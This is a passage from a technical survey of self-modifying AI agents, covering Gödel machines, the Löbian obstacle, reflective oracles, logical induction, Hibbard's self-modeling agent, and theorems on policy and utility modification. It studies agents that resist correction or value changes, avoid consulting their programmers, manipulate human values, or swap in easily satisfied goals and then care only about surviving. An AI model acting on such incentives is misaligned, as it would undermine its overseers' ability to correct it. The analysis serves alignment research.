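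Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among many proof-generating programs in proportion to their starting probabilities. If the right program has a probability of 1/1024 and needs 1,000 steps, the search takes on the order of a million steps. The factor of 1,024 stays the same as problems get harder, so computer scientists regard the method as having the best possible order of growth. But a machine that runs only briefly could run out of time before the search finishes.

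The optimality also depends on the axioms. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the hardware or the environment. A hardware fault could also make the machine's reasoning inconsistent, because the machine can read part of its memory and add what it finds to a proof. Suppose its axioms imply that a certain bit is 0, but radiation has changed it to 1. Once the machine reads the bit, it has a contradiction, from which it can prove anything in standard logic, including that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. To avoid this, the axioms would have to assign probabilities to hardware faults, and Schmidhuber discusses machines with probabilistic hardware.

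In the prize example, a machine with correct axioms would not make the damaging rewrite to its predictive model, because it could not prove that 6 is more than 9. But the machine needs a proof only for rewrites, so the learning algorithm that controls its ordinary actions could still drop an anvil on the computer.

The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, since he thought humans could not do much either without a proof that a rewrite was useful. Engineers, however, adopt many improvements because they worked in tests.

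### The Löbian obstacle

A Gödel machine can rewrite itself into a simpler program that needs no proofs, but it has more trouble approving a successor that will also act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares explain the difficulty using an agent that has a default action for every observation. An untrusted component, the suggester, can propose another action along with a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

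Let T be the formal theory in which the agent checks proofs, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Now suppose that the proposed action is to build a successor of the same design, which will also use T and has an equally good default. The agent would like to prove that the successor will do at least as well as its default. It can begin as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its default action or take an action for which it has a proof in T.
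2. If it takes the default, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If it takes another action, T contains a proof of the statement φ, "this action is at least as good as the default".
4. Therefore φ is true, and the successor does at least as well as the default in this case too.

Step 4 assumes that whatever T proves is true. Write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". The agent acts only on what it can prove in T, so T itself must prove □φ → φ for every action that the successor might take. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out in almost every useful case:

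If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to its axioms. The larger theory then proves that T doesn't prove φ. It therefore proves its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's result, the larger theory is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

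To complete step 4, the agent would therefore need to have proved φ for every action open to the successor. That would mean the default is the worst choice in every situation. If the default is to do nothing, the agent would have to prove that wrecking the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing. A theory that proves only true statements can't prove this.

The agent can act on any particular proof in T. If it could find the successor's proof in advance, it would have proved φ itself and would not need □φ → φ. It needs the general rule only for proofs it hasn't seen, but an agent that can't simulate its successor will almost never have seen the successor's proofs. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

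### Why the agent can't simply assume that its proofs are right

If a designer added the missing rule to T as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every statement, including false ones. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the procrastination paradox.

An agent's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts that whatever it proves is true, so it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and does nothing now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button.

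An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete this argument, so if its default is to press the button, it does so at once. Here, the Löbian obstacle prevents the delay. The paradox can also arise outside formal proofs. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues designed a system that used probabilities to get around the obstacle, and Fallenstein later showed that it permits almost the same endless delay.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have this problem too, because a Gödel machine can't prove that another with the same axioms will be reliable. It may also be unable to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing without it. As far as the machine can prove, its axioms might be inconsistent, and if they were, it might continue and happen to find an invalid argument for the best policy of all, then adopt that policy.

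The machine can avoid this difficulty when its axioms limit how much reward it could earn by continuing. Schmidhuber describes a machine that starts with a long set-up phase in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. No discovery during the set-up phase could earn it more than pressing the lever immediately, so it doesn't need to know whether its later proofs would be sound.

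### Partial remedies and their costs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. One of its remedies uses a series of theories in which T₀ is ZFC and each later theory Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then complete step 4 for a successor that uses T₆.

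However, each successor has a weaker theory than the agent that built it. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another proof-based successor by this argument. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the designers would still have to choose a finite number in advance.

In 2013, Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories in which each theory, Tₙ, proves that the next one, Tₙ₊₁, is right about statements of a certain kind. None of the theories proves anything false. The agent can move to the next theory at every rewrite without running out.

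The drawback is that the agent can accept a statement from its successor only if it has the form "for every time t, some condition holds up to t", where a finite calculation can check the condition for any given t. "The AI never destroys the world" has this form if the environment is computable. The agent cannot accept "The button will eventually get pressed", because no finite period without a press proves it false.

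Fallenstein and Soares adapted this method to expected utility. Suppose the steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, and utility at each step is between 0 and 1. After three steps, all later steps together can add at most 1/4. An action is at least as good as the default if, for every step, its utility up to that step plus the most that later steps could add is at least the default's utility up to that step. Each of these comparisons is a finite calculation, so the whole statement has the required form. The method works only if a program can compute the expected utilities exactly, so it doesn't cover agents that predict with AIXI's mixture of all programs.

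These remedies assume that the successor will check proofs correctly. Fallenstein and Soares allow for a breakdown in which the successor no longer turns observations into actions as designed, and they give it a probability and a single expected utility. For example, if a breakdown has a 5% chance and an expected utility of 2, and the successor will otherwise earn 9, the expected utility of building it is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.65. The agent needs some way outside this calculation to obtain the breakdown's probability and expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares regarded finding a fully satisfying solution to the Löbian obstacle as an open problem.

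Probabilistic reasoning offers another approach because, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013, Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility, including one that chooses its entire policy before it observes anything. They show that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on its behavior and not on whether a modification produced that behavior. The Simpleton Gambit violates this condition because it rewards the agent for the modification itself. They concede that the agent doesn't reason abstractly about a successor, since it works out all the later actions itself in one calculation.

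Their other agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that its other press is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4.50 and pressing green $1, so it presses red. To show that this agent won't prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such failures never occur. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

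### Hibbard's finite logic

Hibbard argued in 2014 that agents could avoid the Löbian obstacle by not using infinite sets. He cited an estimate that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. A finite universe has finitely many possible histories, so in principle one could check a statement about all of them case by case. The resulting theory is consistent and complete, and a mechanical procedure can decide every question in it. Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to theories that include the arithmetic of infinitely many numbers, which Hibbard thought an agent could do without.

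He is right about the logic, but no agent could carry out the check. With two actions and two observations at each step, there are more than 10¹²⁰ possible histories after 200 steps, and a list of them would not fit in the universe. Running a program to find out whether it halts can also take too long. A program with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, but one with just 400 bits of memory has about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible states and could go through a huge number of them first.

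A real agent would therefore need short proofs that each cover many cases, like those mathematicians write. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources for writing and checking proofs, so the theorem still applies to this kind of reasoning when resources are limited. Hibbard considered limited memory, limited speed and inaccurate models of the environment more serious problems than the logical ones.

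### Reflective oracles

AIXI can't include an exact copy of itself among its hypotheses, partly because deterministic programs that predict one another can produce contradictions, as in Matching Pennies. In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues showed that randomness can remove these contradictions.

The oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the oracle itself. Each question consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer at random.

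Suppose M asks the oracle about itself, with p = 0.5, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, M would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong, and always answering 0 would fail in the same way. If the oracle instead flips a fair coin, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are allowed and there is no contradiction. With p = 0.7, the oracle would have to answer 1 in 30% of cases, so that M outputs 1 in the other 70%.

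Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle, which they call a reflective oracle, can answer all such questions consistently. For some finite sets of questions, one can calculate the answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a set of strategies where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The question above leads to a game with three players.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15. Suppose these amounts have utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent defines a program that outputs 1 with probability

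(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375

and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 0.5. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0. The agent's whole decision is one question to the oracle, so it always finishes. Other programs can therefore contain this agent without going into a loop. When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each chooses heads half the time.

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses these oracles to define a version of AIXI that can reason about equally powerful agents. Its hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle. The agent is itself such a program, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent or a successor just as complex. The agent can assign probabilities to the successor's actions by querying the oracle instead of running the successor's code. In a game with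 several equilibria, the oracle's answers also determine which one the players reach, so all the players must consult the same oracle.

### Approximating the oracle

No ordinary computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, showed that one can be limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that gets arbitrarily close to the correct value, although the program may never be able to determine how close it is. For example, a program can output the answer that a calculation will run forever and change that answer if the calculation stops. The answer is eventually right, but if the calculation does run forever, the program never confirms it.

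Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable. An oracle's answers are unconstrained when a probability is exactly p, and those answers could follow a pattern that no program can approximate. The 2016 result shows that some set of answers makes the oracle limit-computable. By comparison, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI itself is not limit-computable, although a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is.

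The paper's title refers to a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. A player who updates on evidence can learn to predict the other players if she initially gives some probability to the strategies they are using. Kalai and Lehrer asked for a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Programs with a reflective oracle form such a class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one.

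An agent can act badly even if its hypotheses include the true process. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that an agent that updates correctly may still play badly in an unknown environment. The thesis calls the solution purely theoretical but suggests that approximating it could lead to practical methods. A planner that must approve a successor by a deadline would have to act on an estimate without knowing how accurate it is.

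### When an agent can rely on its later conclusions

An agent whose estimates improve over time needs some reason to rely on the later ones. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a result that gives one for a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs longer. The program must be a logical inductor, which means that no betting strategy that a fast program can carry out wins an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount.

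Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that the inductor gives to statement φ on day n, let Eₙ be its expectation on that day, and let f(n) be some later day. Then, as n grows,

Pₙ(φ) − Eₙ[P_f(n)(φ)] → 0

For example, on day n the inductor might have to estimate the probability that a program that takes a million steps will output 1. It can't run the program yet, so it assigns a probability of 0.5. It expects that by day f(n) its probability will be either 0.99 or 0.01, with equal chances. These average to 0.5, its present probability. Van Fraassen's Reflection requires the same match for an agent that expects to learn from observation, but the inductor's beliefs can also change through further computation.

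According to a further theorem, called self-trust, the inductor's present probability for φ should be at least about p on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above p. The theorem would fail if the supposition gave an exact value for the later probability. For example, the inductor might suppose that it will later give a probability of exactly 0.4 to the statement "on day f(n), the inductor will give this statement a probability below 0.5". On that supposition, it could conclude that the statement is true and give it a probability of 1 today, instead of 0.4.

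The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one. With p = 0.7 and a margin of 0.01, the supposition counts partly when the later probability is between 0.70 and 0.71, and fully when it is higher. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the inductor limited-precision access to its later beliefs. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of trust, because the inductor never has to prove that its later beliefs will be right.

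The guarantee holds only in the long run and does not limit how far the present probabilities may be from the expected later ones on a particular day. It also applies only to later stages of the same program, not to a successor with a different program, even a better one.

The same restriction means the theorem does not cover damage to the computer. In the theorem, P_f(n) is the probability that the inductor's program produces on day f(n) when it runs correctly, after more deduction and more thinking. If radiation corrupts the computer before then, it will hold some other number. The theorem supports relying on the number the uncorrupted program would have produced, but nobody will have computed it.

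The inductor could still treat the damaged machine's number as evidence and correct for the distortion, as in the drugged coffee example, but it would first have to learn what the damage does.

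## Learning a model of one's own value calculations, 2014–2015

A planner that can't run a successor's calculations may still know from experience how well such successors do. Hibbard based an agent on this idea in 2014. It records the utility that followed each of its past actions, learns to predict that utility, and takes the action with the highest prediction. He called it the self-modeling agent because it learns a model of its own value calculations.

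### Why forward recursion can't score an upgrade

Hibbard begins by noting that the computing power needed to find the best model of the environment grows exponentially with the length of the history. The recursion over future actions also takes a lot of computing power, so a real agent has to approximate both. More computing power would improve the approximations and increase the agent's utility, so an upgrade may be well worth the resources it requires. But forward recursion can't evaluate the upgrade, because the agent can't yet make the calculations that the extra power would allow.

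In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) adds that the recursion can't express damage to the agent or the value of protecting itself. Nor can it express an upgrade that adds new sensors or actions, because its sets of observations and actions are fixed. The claim about damage is true of naive recursion, but Ring and Orseau's equation accounts for damage. Even their planner can't score an upgrade to a program it can't run.

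### Recording what followed each action

At step t, the agent looks back at each earlier step i and computes a value for the action it took then:

ov(i) = [ u(hᵢ) + γ u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) u(hₜ) ] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The numerator adds up the utility from step i to the present, discounted from step i. Dividing by the denominator scales this sum up to estimate the discounted total over an endless future. With γ = 0.5 and a utility of 0.6 at each of two steps, the numerator is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the denominator is 0.75. The result is 1.2, which is also the discounted total when the utility is 0.6 at every step forever.

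The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It then looks for the program q that best explains the enlarged history h′, which is the one that maximizes

P(h′ | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the program's length in bits. For each action a that the agent could take next, this program gives a probability to every value r that the agent might later record for it. The predicted value of the action is

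V(h, a) = Σᵣ P(r | h′, a) · r

and the agent takes the action with the highest V. These formulas contain no maximum over later actions. Whatever the agent does later, well or badly, affects the utility it collects and therefore the values it records. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, compares the design to the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games by learning the values of its actions.

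### A history with one episode of damage

A delivery robot can take the corridor, which earns a utility of 0.6, or a shortcut past a powerful magnet, which earns 0.8. At step 2 it takes the shortcut, and the magnet damages its planning computer. For the next three steps it goes down the corridor to the wrong rooms and earns nothing, while a warning light stays on. Then an engineer repairs the computer. With γ = 0.5, the robot records these values after step 7:

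| Step | Warning light | Action | Utility | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Corridor | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| 2 | Off | Shortcut | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 3 | On | Corridor | 0 | 0.12 |
| 4 | On | Corridor | 0 | 0.24 |
| 5 | On | Corridor | 0 | 0.51 |
| 6 | Off | Corridor | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| 7 | Off | Corridor | 0.6 | 1.20 |

The entry for step 2 is (0.8 + 0.5⁴ × 0.6 + 0.5⁵ × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5⁶), or about 0.87.

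Suppose the robot's model predicts the average of the past entries for the same action and light state. With the light off, the model predicts 1.15 for the corridor and 0.87 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the corridor at step 8. Under naive recursion, the shortcut would score 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4 and the corridor 1.2, so the robot would take the shortcut every time.

The robot can learn this without knowing what the magnet did. Unlike AIXI, it doesn't assume that it will send better commands next time.

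One episode may not be enough to teach the robot, however, because the agent uses only the single most probable program, and each extra rule makes a program longer. Suppose that a rule linking the shortcut to low values adds 10 bits, which divides the program's starting probability by 1,024, but makes the record of each episode 8 times as probable. After three episodes, the program with the rule has gained a factor of only 512, so the agent still uses the program without it. After the fourth, the factor is 4,096 and the agent switches to the program with the rule. A mixture like AIXI's, if it contained only these two programs, would give the rule a probability of one third after the third episode.

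The scaling can also mislead the agent about recent actions. Right after step 2, the recorded value of the shortcut is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, because the formula projects the one good step into the future. The value falls to 1.07 after step 3 and 0.91 after step 4. An action that does damage slowly could look successful for a long time.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines a later agent with a similar design, AIQI, which avoids this by waiting for rewards to arrive. AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, and takes the action with the highest prediction. The returns for the last H − 1 steps depend on rewards that haven't arrived yet, so AIQI adds a return to its history only once every N steps, where N is at least H. It keeps N separate predictors so that one is ready at every step. With H = N = 3, the predictor for step 8 uses the returns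 from steps 2 and 5, both of which the robot knows by the end of step 7.

Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can come arbitrarily close to the best value still attainable, given enough time. It must keep taking some actions at random, and its predictors must include the true probabilities of its own returns, which depend on how it acts. Kim and Lee also showed that a reflective oracle can meet the second condition. But the theorem compares the agent with the best it could do from the history it has reached, so a random action that does permanent harm doesn't count against it. The theorem also assumes that the agent is dualistic, so it doesn't cover damage to the predictors.

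### Predicting strength without predicting moves

Hibbard uses chess to show how an agent could value an upgrade. In 2013, D. R. Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how far ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. If a program is rated 2,400 at a search depth of 10, 2,480 at 11 and 2,550 at 12, its programmers can estimate a rating of about 2,610 at 13 before they build that version, although they can't predict its moves.

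In an email exchange with Hibbard (2015), Benja Fallenstein restated the idea in terms of hardware. If an agent's average score has risen significantly after every upgrade, even a model much too small to simulate the real world can predict that another upgrade will raise it again. This satisfies the principle of Vingean reflection, because the agent reasons about its successor's results without reproducing the successor's thoughts.

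The analogy is weaker for new designs. Ferreira's relationship concerns search depth, so it is of little use for a program that chooses its moves in some other way. Prediction also requires measurements at several depths, and an agent that has never had an upgrade has measurements at only one. The next upgrade may also fall outside the range where the relationship holds.

### What the record can and can't teach

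The self-modeling agent needs no assumptions about what it will become. It can record what follows an upgrade even if the upgrade changes its model, its goals or the way it makes decisions. It can also learn to act at random. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, one version of the agent can let a private source of random numbers choose its action. If a stronger player of Matching Pennies can predict all of the agent's deliberate choices, those choices always lose, while a random choice wins half the time. The agent can learn this difference from the values it has recorded, without working out how its opponent predicts it.

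But the record shows only what happened after an action, which may not be what the action caused. Suppose a robot calls an engineer only when it is damaged, and nothing in its observations reveals the damage. The recorded value averages 0.5 on the steps when it called. On the other ten steps, it was healthy eight times, with a value of 1.2, and damaged twice, with a value of 0.1, for an average of 0.98. A model fitted to these averages would predict that calling the engineer lowers the value, even though calling raised it from 0.1 to 0.5 when the robot was damaged.

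Hibbard proposes a training plan that would help with this. In the first stage, the agent only learns a model of the world, while separate, safe agents act on its behalf. In the second, its designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on it, so that it learns how each affects value. It chooses its own actions only in the third stage. If the designers time these events without regard to the robot's condition, calls to the engineer will occur both when the robot is healthy and when it is damaged, and the misleading association will disappear.

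The designers can use only damage that they can repair, so when the agent faces its first irreversible change, its record will contain nothing like it. Hibbard suggests that the agent could learn from other agents, because its single model covers both itself and its environment. A program with one rule for how magnets affect all robots is shorter than one with separate rules for other robots and for the agent. This gives the agent a reason to apply what it has seen happen to other robots to itself, but Hibbard doesn't prove that it will.

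The record also has to survive the damage. If an accident changed the stored utilities from 0 to 1, the robot would learn to seek out magnets. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard suggests keeping a small amount of memory that the environment can neither read nor alter, and using it to store the keys for codes that authenticate the rest of the memory. The codes would reveal tampering, but they couldn't restore the lost entries.

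A forum post, *World-models containing self-models*, proposes a related solution that keeps some forward planning. In its example, a planner learns a model of which state follows from each state and action. One action brings a moderately large reward but forces the planner to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The model learns what happens when the planner does nothing, but not that this action will leave the planner doing nothing. The planner therefore also learns a second model, which predicts the next state from the current state alone and so includes the planner's own behavior. It uses the first model for its next action and the second for everything after that.

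A commenter on the post objected that such a model skips over the agent, so it can't derive the effects of the agent's code from the code itself. The same applies to a model that predicts values directly. An agent whose last ten software patches all helped would predict that the eleventh will help too, even if a line in that patch would obviously crash the agent. Hibbard partly addresses this by providing tests of new algorithms as built-in functions that the value model can call. A model that uses the test results could then predict a low value for the faulty patch.

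The commenter also pointed out that each hypothesis has little computing power for studying the agent. An agent that tries every hypothesis of up to l bits, for up to t steps each, needs about 2ˡ · t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, this is about a billion steps, but each hypothesis has only 1,000 steps to predict the result. It can find a statistical pattern in that time, but it can't repeat the agent's calculation.

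### When utility depends on the learned model

Hibbard saw no circularity in an agent modeling its own value calculations, because with limited data and computing power it learns only an approximate model. He did see a circularity in how the agent calculates utility. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he had proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. A cleaning robot, for example, would get utility when the room was clean according to its model, so it would gain nothing by covering its camera with a picture of a clean room. But the designers have to specify in advance what the robot should look for in its model, and the specification may not match anything in it.

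Combined with the self-modeling agent, this creates a loop. The recorded values depend on the utilities, and the utilities depend on the model, which the agent fits to a history that includes the recorded values. Hibbard avoids this by computing the utilities from a model that the agent learned at an earlier step. At step 8, the robot can use its model from step 7 to judge how clean the room has been, compute the values, and then fit a new model for step 9.

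This puts the calculations in a workable order but doesn't make the utilities correct. If the step 7 model misclassifies a dirty lens as a dirty floor, the robot records low values for good cleaning, and those values become data for the next model. Hibbard acknowledges that approximate utilities could lead the agent to act against its designers' intentions.

### Motivated value selection

An agent that learns what to value has a further reason to interfere with its own development. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following present ones. In its example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks cake and death each have a 50% chance of being what matters, and it can ask its programmers which is right.

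If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its mixed values. If it asks, it will either produce a cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. Under the same mixed values, these outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average and the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem.

The answer is evidence about which values are correct, and the mistake is to treat it as a change of values. If the agent scores each result by the values it would hold given the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. Sophisticated recursion scores results by the agent's present goals. Here those goals include the agent's uncertainty about what is right, so the agent should take the answer into account.

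In a harder version, the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake" but doesn't adopt that value until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying silent leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a rule like van Fraassen's Reflection, under which no action may change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore value cake already.

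An agent that follows this rule can still have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it can make either three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and will find out whether cake or death is the easy one before it acts. It expects a score of 1.5, but would expect only 1 if it learned that "the moral value is the hard one". It therefore has a reason to avoid learning this, even though cake and death would remain equally likely to be right. Armstrong solves this by requiring the rule to hold given any fact, but he says it isn't clear how to design such an agent.

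Armstrong's alternative is to compensate the agent for the change. If the agent expects 9 under its old utility function and 4 under the new one, the program adds 5 to the agent's utility at the switch, so the agent has no reason to resist the switch or to hasten it. Armstrong concedes that, before the switch, the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

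In his reply to Fallenstein, Hibbard described motivated value selection as one case of a wider inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. Under the definition, the utility function will change as the agent learns, but the planner calculates as if the function will stay the same and so may try to stop the change. He argued that the self-modeling agent can avoid this because it learns how its actions lead to value under the whole definition, including the changes to the utility function.

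This removes one reason to resist correction, but an agent that predicts its scores under changing goals may prefer goals that are easier to meet. Heinisch's Agent 2, which scores each step by the goals it will have at that step, may do the same.

### Actions that change what people value

Hibbard addressed a form of this danger in 2015. To calculate utility from human values, his agent uses its learned model to simulate people at one time, has them judge the world as it is at another, and combines their judgments. An agent with this utility could score well by making people easier to please.

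Hibbard considered having the agent judge all its actions by the values people held at a single time. The agent would then gain nothing by changing people's values. However, its definition would move that time forward as it learned, so the agent might try to prevent the update. He chose instead to judge each action by the values people held just before it. An action can't directly raise its own score by changing people's values, but it can raise the scores of later actions, and he thought this still gave the agent an incentive to alter human values.

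His remedy is to check whether people rate the results of an action more highly after it than they did before. For each later time n, the agent computes

δ(n) = value of the results to people at time n − value of the same results to people just before the action

If the differences fail a test, the agent records a value of 0 for the action. Hibbard offers three possible tests. The strictest requires every δ(n) to be zero or less. Another requires only that their sum be zero or less. The third multiplies each difference by the number of steps since just before the action and requires the sum of these products to be zero or less, so it gives more weight to lasting changes.

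Suppose people would have valued the results at 1.0 before the action, and people at the next three steps value them at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. The differences are −0.3, 0 and 0.2. The action fails the strictest test because of the 0.2. It passes the sum test, because the differences add up to −0.1, but fails the weighted test, because 1 × (−0.3) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. The agent would record 1.0 under the sum test and 0 under either of the others.

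All three tests attribute the whole change in people's values to the action. If people came to like the results for some unrelated reason, the agent would still record a 0. The rule would also penalize some beneficial influence. Teaching someone to read may lead her to value books more, which could reduce the recorded value of the lesson to 0. Yet Hibbard expects advanced AI to give people a better education and thinks human values should develop as a result.

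The rule sets values only for actions the agent has already taken. For the agent to avoid similar actions, its model has to generalize from the zeros in its record, but a new method of manipulation may look nothing like the old ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the model would prevent such actions, though he thought it might be possible to estimate the probability that it would.

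## The 2016 theorems on policy and utility modification

Hibbard's self-modeling agent learns the effects of modifications from its record, and Hibbard had no proof that it would avoid harmful ones. It is easier to prove things about an agent that already knows what each modification will do. In 2016, Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter used such an agent to test the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions pursue them too. The 2016 paper concludes that the argument holds only for an agent that predicts how a modification will change its later actions and judges the results by its present goals.

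### Actions that name the next policy

In the paper's model, an action is a pair (w, p), where w is the worldly part that affects the environment, such as a chess move, and p names the policy the agent will use to choose its next action. An agent that wants to stay as it is names its current policy every time. In another version of the model, the agent names its next utility function instead, and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function.

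The model uses names because the set of actions can't include every possible policy. A policy gives an action for every history, and histories contain past actions. If actions contained whole policies, there would always be more policies than the actions could contain, for the same reason that a set always has more subsets than members. The designer instead lists some policies and names each one. The best policy might be missing from the list, but the paper proves that the designer can always add it. This policy does what the best policy would do if self-modification were impossible, and it names itself at every step.

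The paper also assumes modification independence, which means that the predictive model ρ and the utility function u do not depend on the names. If two histories contain the same worldly actions and observations, ρ predicts the same next observation after both and u assigns both the same number, whatever policies the agent has had. The paper describes this assumption as mainly technical, and as reasonable if nothing outside the agent can respond to its internals.

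### Which goals score the future and which policy acts in it

The paper compares three kinds of agent, which it calls hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. All of them value an action a = (w, p) after a history h by a recursion of the form

Q(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, w) · [ s(hao) + γ Q(hao, d(hao)) ]

Here s(hao) is the score of the step, and d(hao) is the action that the planner assumes will come next. The agents differ only in where they get s and d:

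| Agent | Utility function that gives the score s | Policy that gives the next action d |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have after the step | The present one |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one |
| Realistic | The present one | The one that the action names |

"Present" means at the time of planning, however far ahead the agent calculates. The ignorant agent uses naive recursion and the realistic agent uses sophisticated recursion. The hedonistic agent resembles Heinisch's Agent 2, which scores each step by the goals it will have at that step.

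For example, suppose a chess program expects a utility of 0.6 at every step, which totals 6 when discounted with γ = 0.9. The program can switch to a utility function that gives 1 to every history. Every move is optimal under the new function, so the policy attached to it could play at random and earn only 0.2 per step by the original utility function.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of switching |
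|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 2.4 |

The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move, which the old policy still chooses, and 0.2 for each later move. Switching is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4. The program would also get 2.4 as measured by its original goals, which the paper uses to measure performance.

### Hedonistic agents adopt easier goals

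The utility of each step is at most 1, so the value of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ). A hedonistic agent can always reach this limit by adopting the utility function that is always 1 and selecting it again at every step, whatever actions it takes in the world (Theorem 14). The agent therefore gains from the switch unless it already expects the maximum.

Correctly predicting its later actions would not stop the agent from adopting the new utility function, because that function also assigns a utility of 1 to the results of those actions. The paper notes that the theorem still holds if the hedonistic agent uses its later policies in its forecast.

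After the switch, the agent might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to enjoy its new goals. The paper compares such an agent to a computer virus, which is very simple but can already be hard to stop. The paper doesn't work out which outcome to expect.

### Ignorant agents don't care what they become

Theorem 15 compares two policies that are identical except that, at one step, they select different policies to follow. An ignorant agent values both equally. It assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, so this choice of policy doesn't affect its forecast of later actions, and modification independence prevents the choice from affecting anything else.

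An ignorant agent is therefore indifferent to modifying itself. It may break the tie in any way, so an optimal ignorant policy can replace itself at any time with one that performs arbitrarily badly. The paper's example is an agent that damages its own circuits.

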